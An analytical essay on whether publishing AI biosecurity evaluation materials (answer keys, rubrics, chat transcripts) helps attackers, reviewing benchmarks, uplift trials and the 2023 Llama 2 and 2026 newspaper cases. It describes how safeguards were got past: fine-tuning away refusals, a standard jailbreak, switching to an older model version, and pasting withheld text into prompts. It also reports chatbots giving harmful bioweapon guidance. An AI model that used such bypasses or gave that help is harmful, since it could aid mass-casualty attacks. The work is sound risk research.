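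B3 has no answer key. Experts grade each answer on general scales, which takes longer than machine marking, but Ackerman and colleagues argue that this approach minimizes the information hazard because the correct answers are not online. They were more worried about how the material was arranged. They published the broad outline behind the test, with its nine categories and 27 subdivisions, but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because an attacker might use it as a step-by-step "blueprint". They also left out of the paper the list of 124 questions that had drawn the most dangerous answers from the model, which would have shown attackers which questions were worth asking.

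### Why realistic tests are harder to publish

Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about real danger than either WMDP or LAB-Bench. Its answers are also the hardest of the three to find in print, and the two facts are probably related. If a paper describes both a problem and its solution, a model can pass by recalling the paper. To test practical skill, question writers need problems that no paper covers, and must supply the answers from experience. The answer key may be the first written record of those answers. Tests that measure practical skill better therefore tend to have answer keys that are more hazardous to publish.

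The same thing happens in tests of harmless laboratory work. Like ProtocolQA, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) starts from published protocols, but it uses changes that scientists made to them for real experiments rather than planted errors. Each of its 149 tasks has a rubric based on what the scientist changed. The tasks are closer to everyday laboratory work, and a reader can no longer find the answers by looking up the original protocols. They are also harder for models. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. A rubric made this way for a dangerous procedure would contain the unpublished adjustments that made the procedure work.

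Realism can also make the structure of a test more sensitive. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a biosecurity benchmark for models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Its design principles include testing skills that could help an attacker cause serious harm while minimising information hazards. Another principle is to match the tasks to the steps on a path to harm, so that the scores together show whether a model could complete the whole path. This makes it harder to minimise information hazards, because a set of tasks that covers every step comes close to the ordered list that Ackerman and colleagues withheld.

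Test designers can weaken the link between a test's validity and its hazard, but each method has a limitation. They can make a question harder by lengthening the protocol, as in LABBench2, but this mostly tests careful reading. They can also ask about knowledge closely related to the hazardous knowledge, as Li and colleagues did, and check that scores on the public questions track scores on a private set. This worked for multiple-choice questions about facts, but nobody has shown that it works for troubleshooting skill.

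Test writers can also ask hard practical questions about less dangerous subjects. VCT does this to some extent, since its writers left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a whole attack. An answer key to VCT would be a collection of separate fixes, with no plan connecting them. But some hazard remains, because the same fix may work for both a harmless virus and a dangerous one. AI Frontiers argues that the skills VCT measures would be as useful to people with bad intentions as to legitimate researchers.

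### What a key adds for someone with a chatbot

If the baseline includes public AI models as well as the literature, the amount that an answer key to VCT adds has been shrinking since early 2025. The last column of the table shows how often the key would correct a test-taker's answer, assuming the key is right.

| Test-taker | Score on VCT | Answers the key would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists with internet access | about 22% | 78% |
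| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | 39% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the figures for the two Astra models come from its report on GPT-6.2 Astra. About two in five of the newest model's answers are still wrong, and the user doesn't know which. With the answer key, the user could correct those and confirm the rest.

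How much this matters depends on whether the key covers the user's own problems. Suppose a project runs into five problems of this kind, and the model has a 61% chance of giving the right advice on each. The user would get good advice on all five about 8% of the time (0.61⁵). A key that covered all five would raise this to 100%, but if each problem had only a 5% chance of being in the key, the figure would rise to about 10%. The second case seems more realistic for most projects, because VCT has a few hundred questions spread across all of virology. The first would be more realistic if testers published the key to a test that followed a single project from start to finish.

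The value of the answer key also depends on how GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are spread across the questions, which the average score does not show. If the model always gets the same 61% of the questions right and the others wrong, asking again would not help, and the key would supply answers that a user could not get from the model. If it is right about 61% of the time on every question, a user could ask each one ten times and take the most common answer, which would usually be right, so the key would add little.

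SecureBio averages its scores over at least ten runs, so it should be able to tell which is closer to the truth, but the headline figure doesn't show it. Sivakumar and Singhal's results suggest that some errors persist, because the models fell short of full marks even when only the best of ten attempts at each task counted.

Safeguards complicate the comparison because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. It cautions that the scores describe how well a model does on the questions it answers, not how much help ordinary users can get. On two of SecureBio's other biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right, its user gets correct answers to only 30% of the questions, and the answer key would supply the other 70%.

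An attacker who is refused, though, can rephrase the question or try another model, and in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, few of the participants with AI access showed any sign of trouble with safeguards. A fair baseline is therefore the best answer from any public model that will respond. That answer could be much better than the most cautious model's and somewhat worse than the most capable model's.

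Even with that baseline, refusals are a reason for care, because developers try to block the questions they consider most dangerous. If the blocks work, public models help least with those questions, so a published answer key would add the most there. Anyone who had the key could also bypass the blocks completely.

Tests also go out of date. By 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that models were scoring about as high as they could. VCT was the exception. Evaluators learn little more from a saturated test, so they need new questions that the best models still get wrong. SecureBio now also uses World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge on which GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models.

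## What people and models achieve when they have the text: controlled experiments

An answer key that nobody could reconstruct from papers or chatbots is dangerous only if someone can turn it into a working procedure. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from uplift trials, which compare a group that has only the internet with a group that has an AI model. The internet-only group shows how much people can do with published text they have to find themselves. The other group gets text that the model has selected and fitted to their question. If that group does much better, selection matters, and a rubric compiled by experts may also help an attacker. If it does no better, a rubric would help little unless it is more accurate than the model.

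### Attack plans and written answers in 2024

Two studies from January 2024 used chatbots that are now long out of date. The studies are still useful for their methods and for showing what the researchers chose to keep private.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Three extra teams with other mixes of skills also had chatbots, bringing the total to 15. Eight specialists scored the biology and the logistics of every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan with 9 for logistics and 1 for biology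 got 3 rather than 5.

The plans written with chatbots were not significantly better or worse than those written with the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues also judged that the chatbots' troubling answers mostly matched what was easy to find online. But only four teams were internet-only. If each team counts as one observation, comparing them with the eight chatbot teams gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, which would put the average chatbot team ahead of about 95% of internet-only teams. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

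Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than the chatbot. Walsh (2024), who criticised both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to one of the extra teams, whose members knew chatbots well but lacked experience in biology or operations. That team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding regular teams. One team's score could be luck, but it suggests that the hazard of a document depends heavily on who reads it.

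Mouton and colleagues published the scoring scale and an outline of each scenario but left out details that could help an attacker. They also did not name the chatbots, which makes the result harder to compare with later ones. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take a more worried view of newer models in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon, but examples alone cannot show how much worse the same users would do with only a search engine.

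OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of making and using a weapon, and specialists marked the answers against detailed rubrics. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness, a measure of whether people included the tacit details needed to carry out the steps, by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students.

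None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction, and OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. With 25 people in each half-group, even an uncorrected comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Walsh also criticised the marking. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so a nearly complete answer could score about the same as an empty one.

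The biologists gained more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the difference arose because skilled readers get more out of good text and how much arose from the safeguards.

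OpenAI released its results and one example task with a few of the marking criteria, but withheld the other tasks and the full rubrics as information hazards. It also concluded that methods and troubleshooting tips for making biological threats were "just a quick internet search away". The confidentiality training for participants helps to explain this apparent contradiction. It used the aggregation argument, warning them that their answers could help an adversary even if everything in them came from open sources.

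OpenAI had already reduced that hazard by basing each task on a different organism and process, so that nobody could combine the five answers into one plan. The same precaution would make the rubrics safer to publish, although each would still be an expert's account of one dangerous step.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had to apply what they read in a laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates and half from biological subjects, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anyone for technical help.

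The researchers randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The main outcome was whether people could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did all three. The risk ratio, or the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true internet-only rate was 6.6%, the true rate with the models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

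Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper end by coincidence.) Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

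The clearest benefit came in growing cells. In the group with the models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with the models completed each step in all but one case. Text from a model therefore seems to help novices get started and get further. Few of them finish in eight weeks, but a real attacker might have longer.

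More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group kept their cells healthy through three rounds of growth, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be difficult. This counts against the overcaution argument's claim that no document can supply hands-on skill. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some of what they learned probably came from watching somebody work, which a rubric cannot offer.

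Hong and colleagues published the exact pass mark for each task, such as the minimum share of living cells. A pass mark describes a good result but not how to get one. For the stalled beer, it might be "finishes at or below 1.012", whereas the five-point rubric explains what the brewer should do. Evaluators who score physical results can therefore publish their scoring rules at much less risk than those who score written plans. An attacker could still use a pass mark to check finished work.

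### Novices at a computer

The models made a much bigger difference on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task under one condition.

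Novices' chance of answering correctly rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with the models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22%.

Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. Over time, the internet-only group's scores stayed mostly flat, while the scores of participants with the models rose on most of the tests. This supports the aggregation argument, but it is not a pure test, because the models could also reason their way to answers that nobody had written down.

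The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on. The internet-only group averaged 58.2% and the group with the models averaged 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper changed the task from searching the literature to reading. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, also says that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of the models.

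This result is the closest these trials come to a test of publication, because everyone received a document that an expert had picked for the task. It suggests that the right document can give a novice much of the help that a chatbot does. But only about 15 people took part, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part. Nobody attempted the task without the document, so the result does not show how much it helped.

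The paper was already public, and the researchers only identified it as the one to read. Answer keys often cite sources, and these citations could direct an attacker to relevant papers in the same way. An evaluator who removes the answers but leaves the references may therefore reduce the hazard less than expected.

Novices also failed to use the models' full capability, scoring 42.2% on LAB-Bench with model access, while the models alone scored 60.5%. Most participants with access tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. An official answer key would resolve that uncertainty for any question it covered.

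Zhang and colleagues described each test and released aggregated results, but they kept the private questions confidential. Participants agreed not to share them, and the researchers who ran the sessions could not see the private answers.

### What the trials imply for a rubric

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI models, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Plan an attack | No significant difference |
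| OpenAI | 50 biologists and 50 students | Answer questions on five stages of an attack | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 (biologists) and 0.25 (students), not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Complete the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% and 6.6%, risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, unplanned analysis | The same 153 | Complete a typical laboratory task | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
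| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answer questions and do computer-based tasks | Over 17% and about 5%, odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Zhang and colleagues, paper supplied | About 15 novices | Do a long virology task | 53.4% and 58.2%, not significant |

Supporters of publication can make a strong argument from the laboratory trial. For eight weeks, several of the best models of the time answered novices' questions and looked at their photographs, yet hardly anyone finished the core sequence. If interactive help made so little difference, a static rubric should make even less.

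The weak point in this argument is that a rubric may be more accurate than a chatbot. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with the models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. Finishing this task was the only one of the 22 steps at which they fell behind that group. A correct list of materials, which an answer key might well contain, would have prevented some of those mistakes. The trial therefore shows what novices can do with responsive but unreliable help, whereas a published key would offer reliable help that can't respond to questions.

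The trial's models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. This makes the trial less reassuring about AI, but it doesn't weaken the case for publication, because a rubric adds less as public models improve.

The intervals are too wide to rule out an effect that would matter, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to call the extra risk negligible. If an attacker has a 0.10% chance of success, multiplying that by 1.4 gives 0.14%, and multiplying it by 2.62 gives 0.26%. Both increases are larger than the rise to 0.11% that added 1,000 expected deaths in the earlier invented example. Nobody knows whether a ratio measured on harmless tasks would apply to a real attack, or whether a rubric would have an effect anywhere near as large as a chatbot's.

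None of these trials put trained biologists in a laboratory, although they may be the readers best able to follow a rubric. But Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions. Experts may therefore already get most of what they need from public models. The trials don't show which effect is larger.

### Models that can use what they never learned

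AI systems can also read a published answer key, which could undo developers' efforts to keep hazardous biology out of their models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that approach by training several small language models from scratch. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from an automatically generated list of warning words, which cut about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

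The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about hazardous biology did not easily restore the missing knowledge. But the models could use relevant information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had never read about brewing might still answer the question about the stalled beer if someone pasted the rubric into the prompt.

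Filtering might keep the answer key out of a model's memory, but a model with web search could still find and read it when someone asked a related question, even if that person didn't know the key existed. A key to a few hundred questions would also fit easily into the prompt of many current models. At 200 tokens per answer, a key to 300 questions would be 60,000 tokens long, or one five-thousandth of the text that the filtered models withstood in training. An attacker with a filtered model would find it much easier to paste in the key than to retrain the model on a large collection of papers.

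O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some protection against information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tried worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. A company that runs its own model can also monitor conversations and block search results, but it loses that control once it lets people download the model.

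These results apply to any useful text, including ordinary scientific papers, so an answer key matters most when it contains a fix that nobody else has written down. WMDP's multiple-choice questions are also an easy test of whether a model can use supplied text, because choosing an answer from supplied facts is much simpler than applying one laboratory's fix to another laboratory's failed experiment.

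Publication is therefore most dangerous when the material contains troubleshooting advice that isn't already public and the model lacks the knowledge to work it out. The most capable public models already do well on virology questions, so this case would matter more if filtering became common. Evaluators could reduce the risk by requiring registration, which would keep an answer key out of ordinary web searches but still let researchers use it.

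Publication of WMDP's questions also helped O'Brien and colleagues measure whether filtering worked, and made it easier for other groups to compare this defence with their own. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of warning words from documents that the WMDP team shares with registered researchers.

### The missing trial

A full trial of the effects of publication would randomise access to the materials of a harmless evaluation. The tasks that Sivakumar and Singhal built from scientists' unpublished changes to harmless protocols would be a good model, but the researchers would need new ones so that neither the participants nor their chatbots could find the answers online. Brewing beer would be a poor subject because the internet is full of brewing guides, so a rubric might add less than it would for a badly documented procedure.

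The trial would need six groups. The success rates below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| What participants already have | No evaluation materials | With the rubric | With the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature only | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Literature and public AI models | 60% | 63% | 66% |

In this example, the rubric adds 15 percentage points for people who have only the literature, but just three for people who also have public models. If the overcaution argument is right, the number in the bottom row should be small. If the rubric still added 15 points there, that would be evidence against the argument, at least for rubrics of that kind. The transcripts should come from a model more capable than any the participants can use, because developers have most reason to withhold those transcripts.

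By the same formula as before, such a trial would need about 170 people per group to distinguish 40% from 55%, and about 520 per group, or more than 3,000 in total, to show that the rubric helps less when people have public models. Distinguishing 60% from 63% would take about 4,100 per group.

Researchers could reduce these numbers by giving each person several short tasks and providing the rubric for only some of them. Zhang and colleagues varied AI access this way for ten of their participants. Scoring intermediate steps would also help, since Hong and colleagues found patterns in those steps that didn't show in the final success rates.

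Some participants could also receive a redacted rubric, or one for a similar task with a different fault, to show how closely a rubric has to match the user's problem. Others could receive transcripts with the grader's marks removed. The researchers should also recruit biology graduates, since the existing laboratory trial tested only beginners.

A cheaper version could use AI systems as participants. Researchers could ask several public models to plan the harmless procedure, with and without the rubric in the prompt, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which ones used the rubric. Thousands of runs would cost far less than a laboratory trial. They would measure only how much the rubric improves a written plan, but if it didn't improve the models' plans, it would be unlikely to give much help to someone who could ask the same models.

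The simplest way to start getting results from a real laboratory would be to add groups that receive a rubric to the next uplift trial. Another team could adapt Hong and colleagues' analysis plan and code. Because the procedure would be harmless, that team could publish everything afterwards, including the rubric and the transcripts.

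## What happened when model transcripts were shown or held back

Researchers and companies have had to decide how to handle real transcripts without waiting for such a trial. Two cases are well documented. In 2023, a research team published a study of an AI model and kept most of its chat logs private. In 2026, scientists gave chatbot conversations to a newspaper, which described them but omitted many details. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was involved in both cases.

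### A study without its chat logs

A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. If a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this could help people start pandemics. They used Llama 2, whose weights Meta had recently released. Seventeen people, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of the model and were told to make their pretended bad intentions obvious. The ordinary version almost always refused. Outside developers had trained the other version to stop refusing, at a cost of about $200.

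Before marking the results, the team privately worked out several routes to the virus from papers and websites, and listed the key information each route required, in effect creating a rubric. No participant found everything needed for any route, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the uncensored model themselves about what participants had missed, and reported that it could supply every missing item.

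The paper's information hazard policy defines such hazards as information that could cause significant harm and "is not readily available elsewhere". Gopal and colleagues printed some of the model's replies, most of them cut off before the substance, and omitted the detailed logs. A diagram shows the routes and how many participants found each item, but the key information is redacted because the routes might not be obvious. Readers with "legitimate interests" could ask Esvelt for more logs, and he would consider each request individually. The team took these precautions even though it thought the virus it had picked had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today.

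The same paper says that publications and online resources contain enough information to map out several feasible routes. That fits the policy only if "readily" is read strictly. The facts were public, but nobody had published a list of the ones that mattered. The policy therefore depends on treating the collected facts as more sensitive than the same facts scattered across sources, which is a better reason to withhold the checklist than the logs.

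The logs contained many errors. One participant noted that the papers and database entries the model cited were often fake, and the team said false answers had wasted a lot of people's time. According to Gopal and colleagues, the uncensored model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A novice reading the logs would have trouble doing this unless the checklist came with them.

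Outsiders could also have produced similar logs. The uncensored model was publicly available. The team spent about $20 training it further on virology papers, which they said did not appreciably improve it. Outsiders mainly lacked the questions that had worked and the experts' view of the answers.

### What the critics could not check

Soon after the study appeared, a pseudonymous critic pointed out that it had no group using only a search engine. The participants learned a lot during the exercise, but they might have learned as much without the model, so the study could not show how much the model had added.

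The critic also complained that readers could not check some of the claims. People had objected to the first version of the paper because the team trained the model on virology papers and then criticized it for knowing virology. The team said in a revised version that the extra training had made no appreciable difference, but gave no comparison to support this. Logs from the uncensored model before and after the extra training could have helped readers check that claim.

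These gaps mattered more because the paper also recommended new laws. Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release a model's weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it. Critics later argued that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret evidence must make its public reasoning easy to test. They said it should also invite people who disagree to work with it, and pay them.

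One of the study's authors conceded that a search-only group would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed a control group beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that the main concern was future models, which would be more capable and make fewer mistakes.

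The author added that the team might still be able to run a control group, since the paper had left out most of the details of the routes. If the paper had included the answers, people in a later search-only group could have found them there, which is a reason for secrecy separate from the risk of attackers.

Secrecy does not explain why the study had no control group. The team could have graded a search-only group against the same private checklist and published both groups' average scores without revealing anything about the routes. The RAND and OpenAI trials published such comparisons a few months later.

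An employee of SecureBio, where several of the authors worked, defended the omissions, arguing that publishing a realistic path for non-experts could make it more likely that somebody would follow it. The employee also acknowledged a drawback of relying on private evidence. If someone misinterprets an example that seems too dangerous to share, outsiders who have not seen it cannot correct the mistake.

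This is a good defence of keeping the checklist private, but offering access on request was a weak substitute for outside checking. The paper doesn't say what counts as a legitimate interest, and a critic would have had to apply to one of the authors. An independent virologist with access to all the logs could have reported how accurate they were and whether they contained anything hard to find elsewhere.

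### A newspaper with more than a dozen conversations

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published on 29 April 2026, is based on more than a dozen conversations from scientists who test products for AI companies. Some were with models anyone could use.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot for its maker before release. He asked the newspaper not to print the name of the pathogen or other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement. Esvelt shared some conversations but withheld others he considered too dangerous. Another scientist described long instructions for making a virus that a Google product had given him. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisals.

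Of these omissions, the chatbot's name, which the confidentiality agreement kept secret, is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. Relman said that the company added some safeguards after his tests but that he thought them insufficient. Other experts cannot test whether he is right without knowing which chatbot he tested. But naming it could tell attackers which product to try, so the company might have had a safety reason to object even without the agreement.

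The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described some of the proposed strategies as "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details in some chats could help skilled biologists devise and refine plans. He said experienced people may have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus but was concerned about experienced people using AI.

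If Kuhn is right, people who make the overcaution argument dismiss skilled readers too quickly. A trained biologist may know how to grow a virus but lack a workable plan for using it, which a document could supply. But the article quotes only some of the seven experts and gives no scores, so its readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. The newspaper could have asked the experts to rate each transcript for accuracy and novelty, as the B3 team did with its model's answers, and printed the ratings without the content.

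The newspaper omitted many working details but still printed the general ideas behind several conversations, including one that Kuhn thought could be useful to skilled people. In Bostrom's terms, this removed much of the data hazard but left some of the idea hazard, and an expert's endorsement may have increased the attention hazard. Esvelt and other scientists worried that news articles could give attackers a road map, but they also hoped that public scrutiny would lead companies to make their products safer.

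### If the conversations were harmless

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI told The New York Times that the chats were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. A Google spokesperson said the company's biologists had found that Gemini's answers to Esvelt were publicly available information and not harmful. An OpenAI spokesperson said that one of the ChatGPT examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

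If the three companies are right that the disputed chats are harmless because they contain only public facts and lack practical detail, they have little reason to withhold similar test transcripts on safety grounds. The same content does not become hazardous when it comes from an official evaluation. The article does not mention any of the companies offering to publish the chats, which would have let other experts judge them.

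The companies could reply that their denials covered only a few chats, many of them with public models. A transcript from a more capable model without safeguards might contain much more. That is a good reason to withhold those transcripts, but not all transcripts.

The companies could also say that they often block answers that are probably harmless. Sanderford said Anthropic accepted some unnecessary refusals out of caution. Google's spokesperson said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for virus instructions. Broad blocking makes sense for live conversations because a company has to decide instantly about huge numbers of requests. But a company can spend weeks reading a test transcript and having experts remove the few dangerous passages.

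A company has an incentive to play down its model's answers when a newspaper exposes them, and to emphasise the danger when outsiders ask to see its tests. Both judgements may still be honest. To check, the same reviewers could apply the same written criteria to both sets of conversations without knowing the source of each.

OpenAI's employees seem to have been more worried about some other conversations than its spokesperson was about the example in the article. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that some users had received step-by-step guides that employees said high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not report any incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. These conversations may have been much worse than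 the earlier ones, so they do not contradict OpenAI's statement about those. Outsiders cannot compare the two sets because they have neither set of transcripts.

### What redaction achieves while the model still answers

The scientists' position also needs explaining, because leaving a dangerous answer out of a newspaper does not make it unavailable if a public chatbot will give it to anyone who asks.

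Redaction may help by not telling attackers what to ask. Relman's experience suggests this benefit may be limited, since he said the chatbot was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". An attacker who spent an evening with the same chatbot might also have gotten ideas without knowing what to ask.

Redaction can also keep attackers from learning which answers are right. If a chatbot suggests ten remedies for a stalled beer fermentation and only one works, a transcript in which a master brewer endorses that one is more useful than the chatbot itself. The New York Times printed the experts' opinions but left out most of the transcripts' content, which is much safer than printing both together.

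How much redaction achieves therefore depends on whether people can still get the answer elsewhere, and on how easily they can recognise it.

**Public models that still answer.** Anyone could download the uncensored version of Llama 2, which had no working safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once people have copies, so keeping the logs private would not have given anyone time to fix it. One author said the study aimed to warn about future models without making people more likely to misuse the current ones. That was reasonable in 2023, but today's public models are far more capable. The unmarked logs would probably add almost nothing now, while the checklist might still save someone work.

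Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that the model would refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. If the correction works, publishing an old transcript could make the answer available again. Computer security researchers often publish the details of a software flaw after the maker has repaired it, because the attack no longer works on updated machines. That practice is a poor guide here, because changing a chatbot's filters does not stop a biological method from working.

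However, many corrections are incomplete. When the New York Times asked the corrected version of Claude about the same threat, the model refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which then discussed the subject in detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The newspaper also used a standard jailbreak, a prompt known to get past safety filters, to make ChatGPT discuss a virus featured in a 2023 White House demonstration. The article cites a report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests. An evaluator should put the same questions to older versions and other companies' models before treating a correction as a reason for secrecy.

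Redaction protects the most when the transcript comes from a model that has no safeguards and that outsiders cannot use, because readers may have no other way to get the answers. Relman's conversation is the closest example in the article, since he tested the chatbot before its release. The article does not say whether the chatbot had safeguards at the time. The companies' assurances about public chatbots are weak evidence about transcripts like this one.

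Even these transcripts can become less hazardous with age. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that they were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. If so, Anthropic should be able to release many transcripts from its tests of how useful those models were to experts. It would need to review transcripts from novice-focused tests separately, because the models' safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from getting help recreating known weapons.

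### What happened afterwards

No known attack or attempted attack has been traced to either publication. As with WMDP, that is weak evidence of safety. Both publications also left out the most hazardous material, so even strong evidence that they did no harm would not show that the full transcripts were safe to publish.

The newspaper had to make its omissions before publication, because any detail in the article would have spread too quickly for a later correction to work. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarised the article on the day it appeared, and at least one newspaper abroad reprinted it in full.

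The benefits of the two disclosures are modest but easier to see, and none of them required printing a full transcript. The dispute over the 2023 study revealed that it had no control group, and the authors said they would distinguish more clearly between current and future models. The New York Times article led the companies to respond publicly to specific examples, and its reporters tested the chatbots themselves and found gaps in the safeguards.

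Private warnings have had mixed results. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, argued that companies cannot fix problems that no expert warns them about, and Anthropic did adjust its filters for the agricultural threat. For the White House demonstration, Esvelt used ChatGPT's instructions to prepare a box of unassembled biological components. A colleague took it to a meeting on biological risks, so officials could see the problem without anyone publishing the instructions. Yet nearly three years later, a standard jailbreak still got ChatGPT to discuss details of the virus. The article does not say whether those details would have helped anyone make it.

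Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. He wrote that it also withheld the specific biological agents, but his article names one, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, names a virus or family of viruses in three of the five cases.

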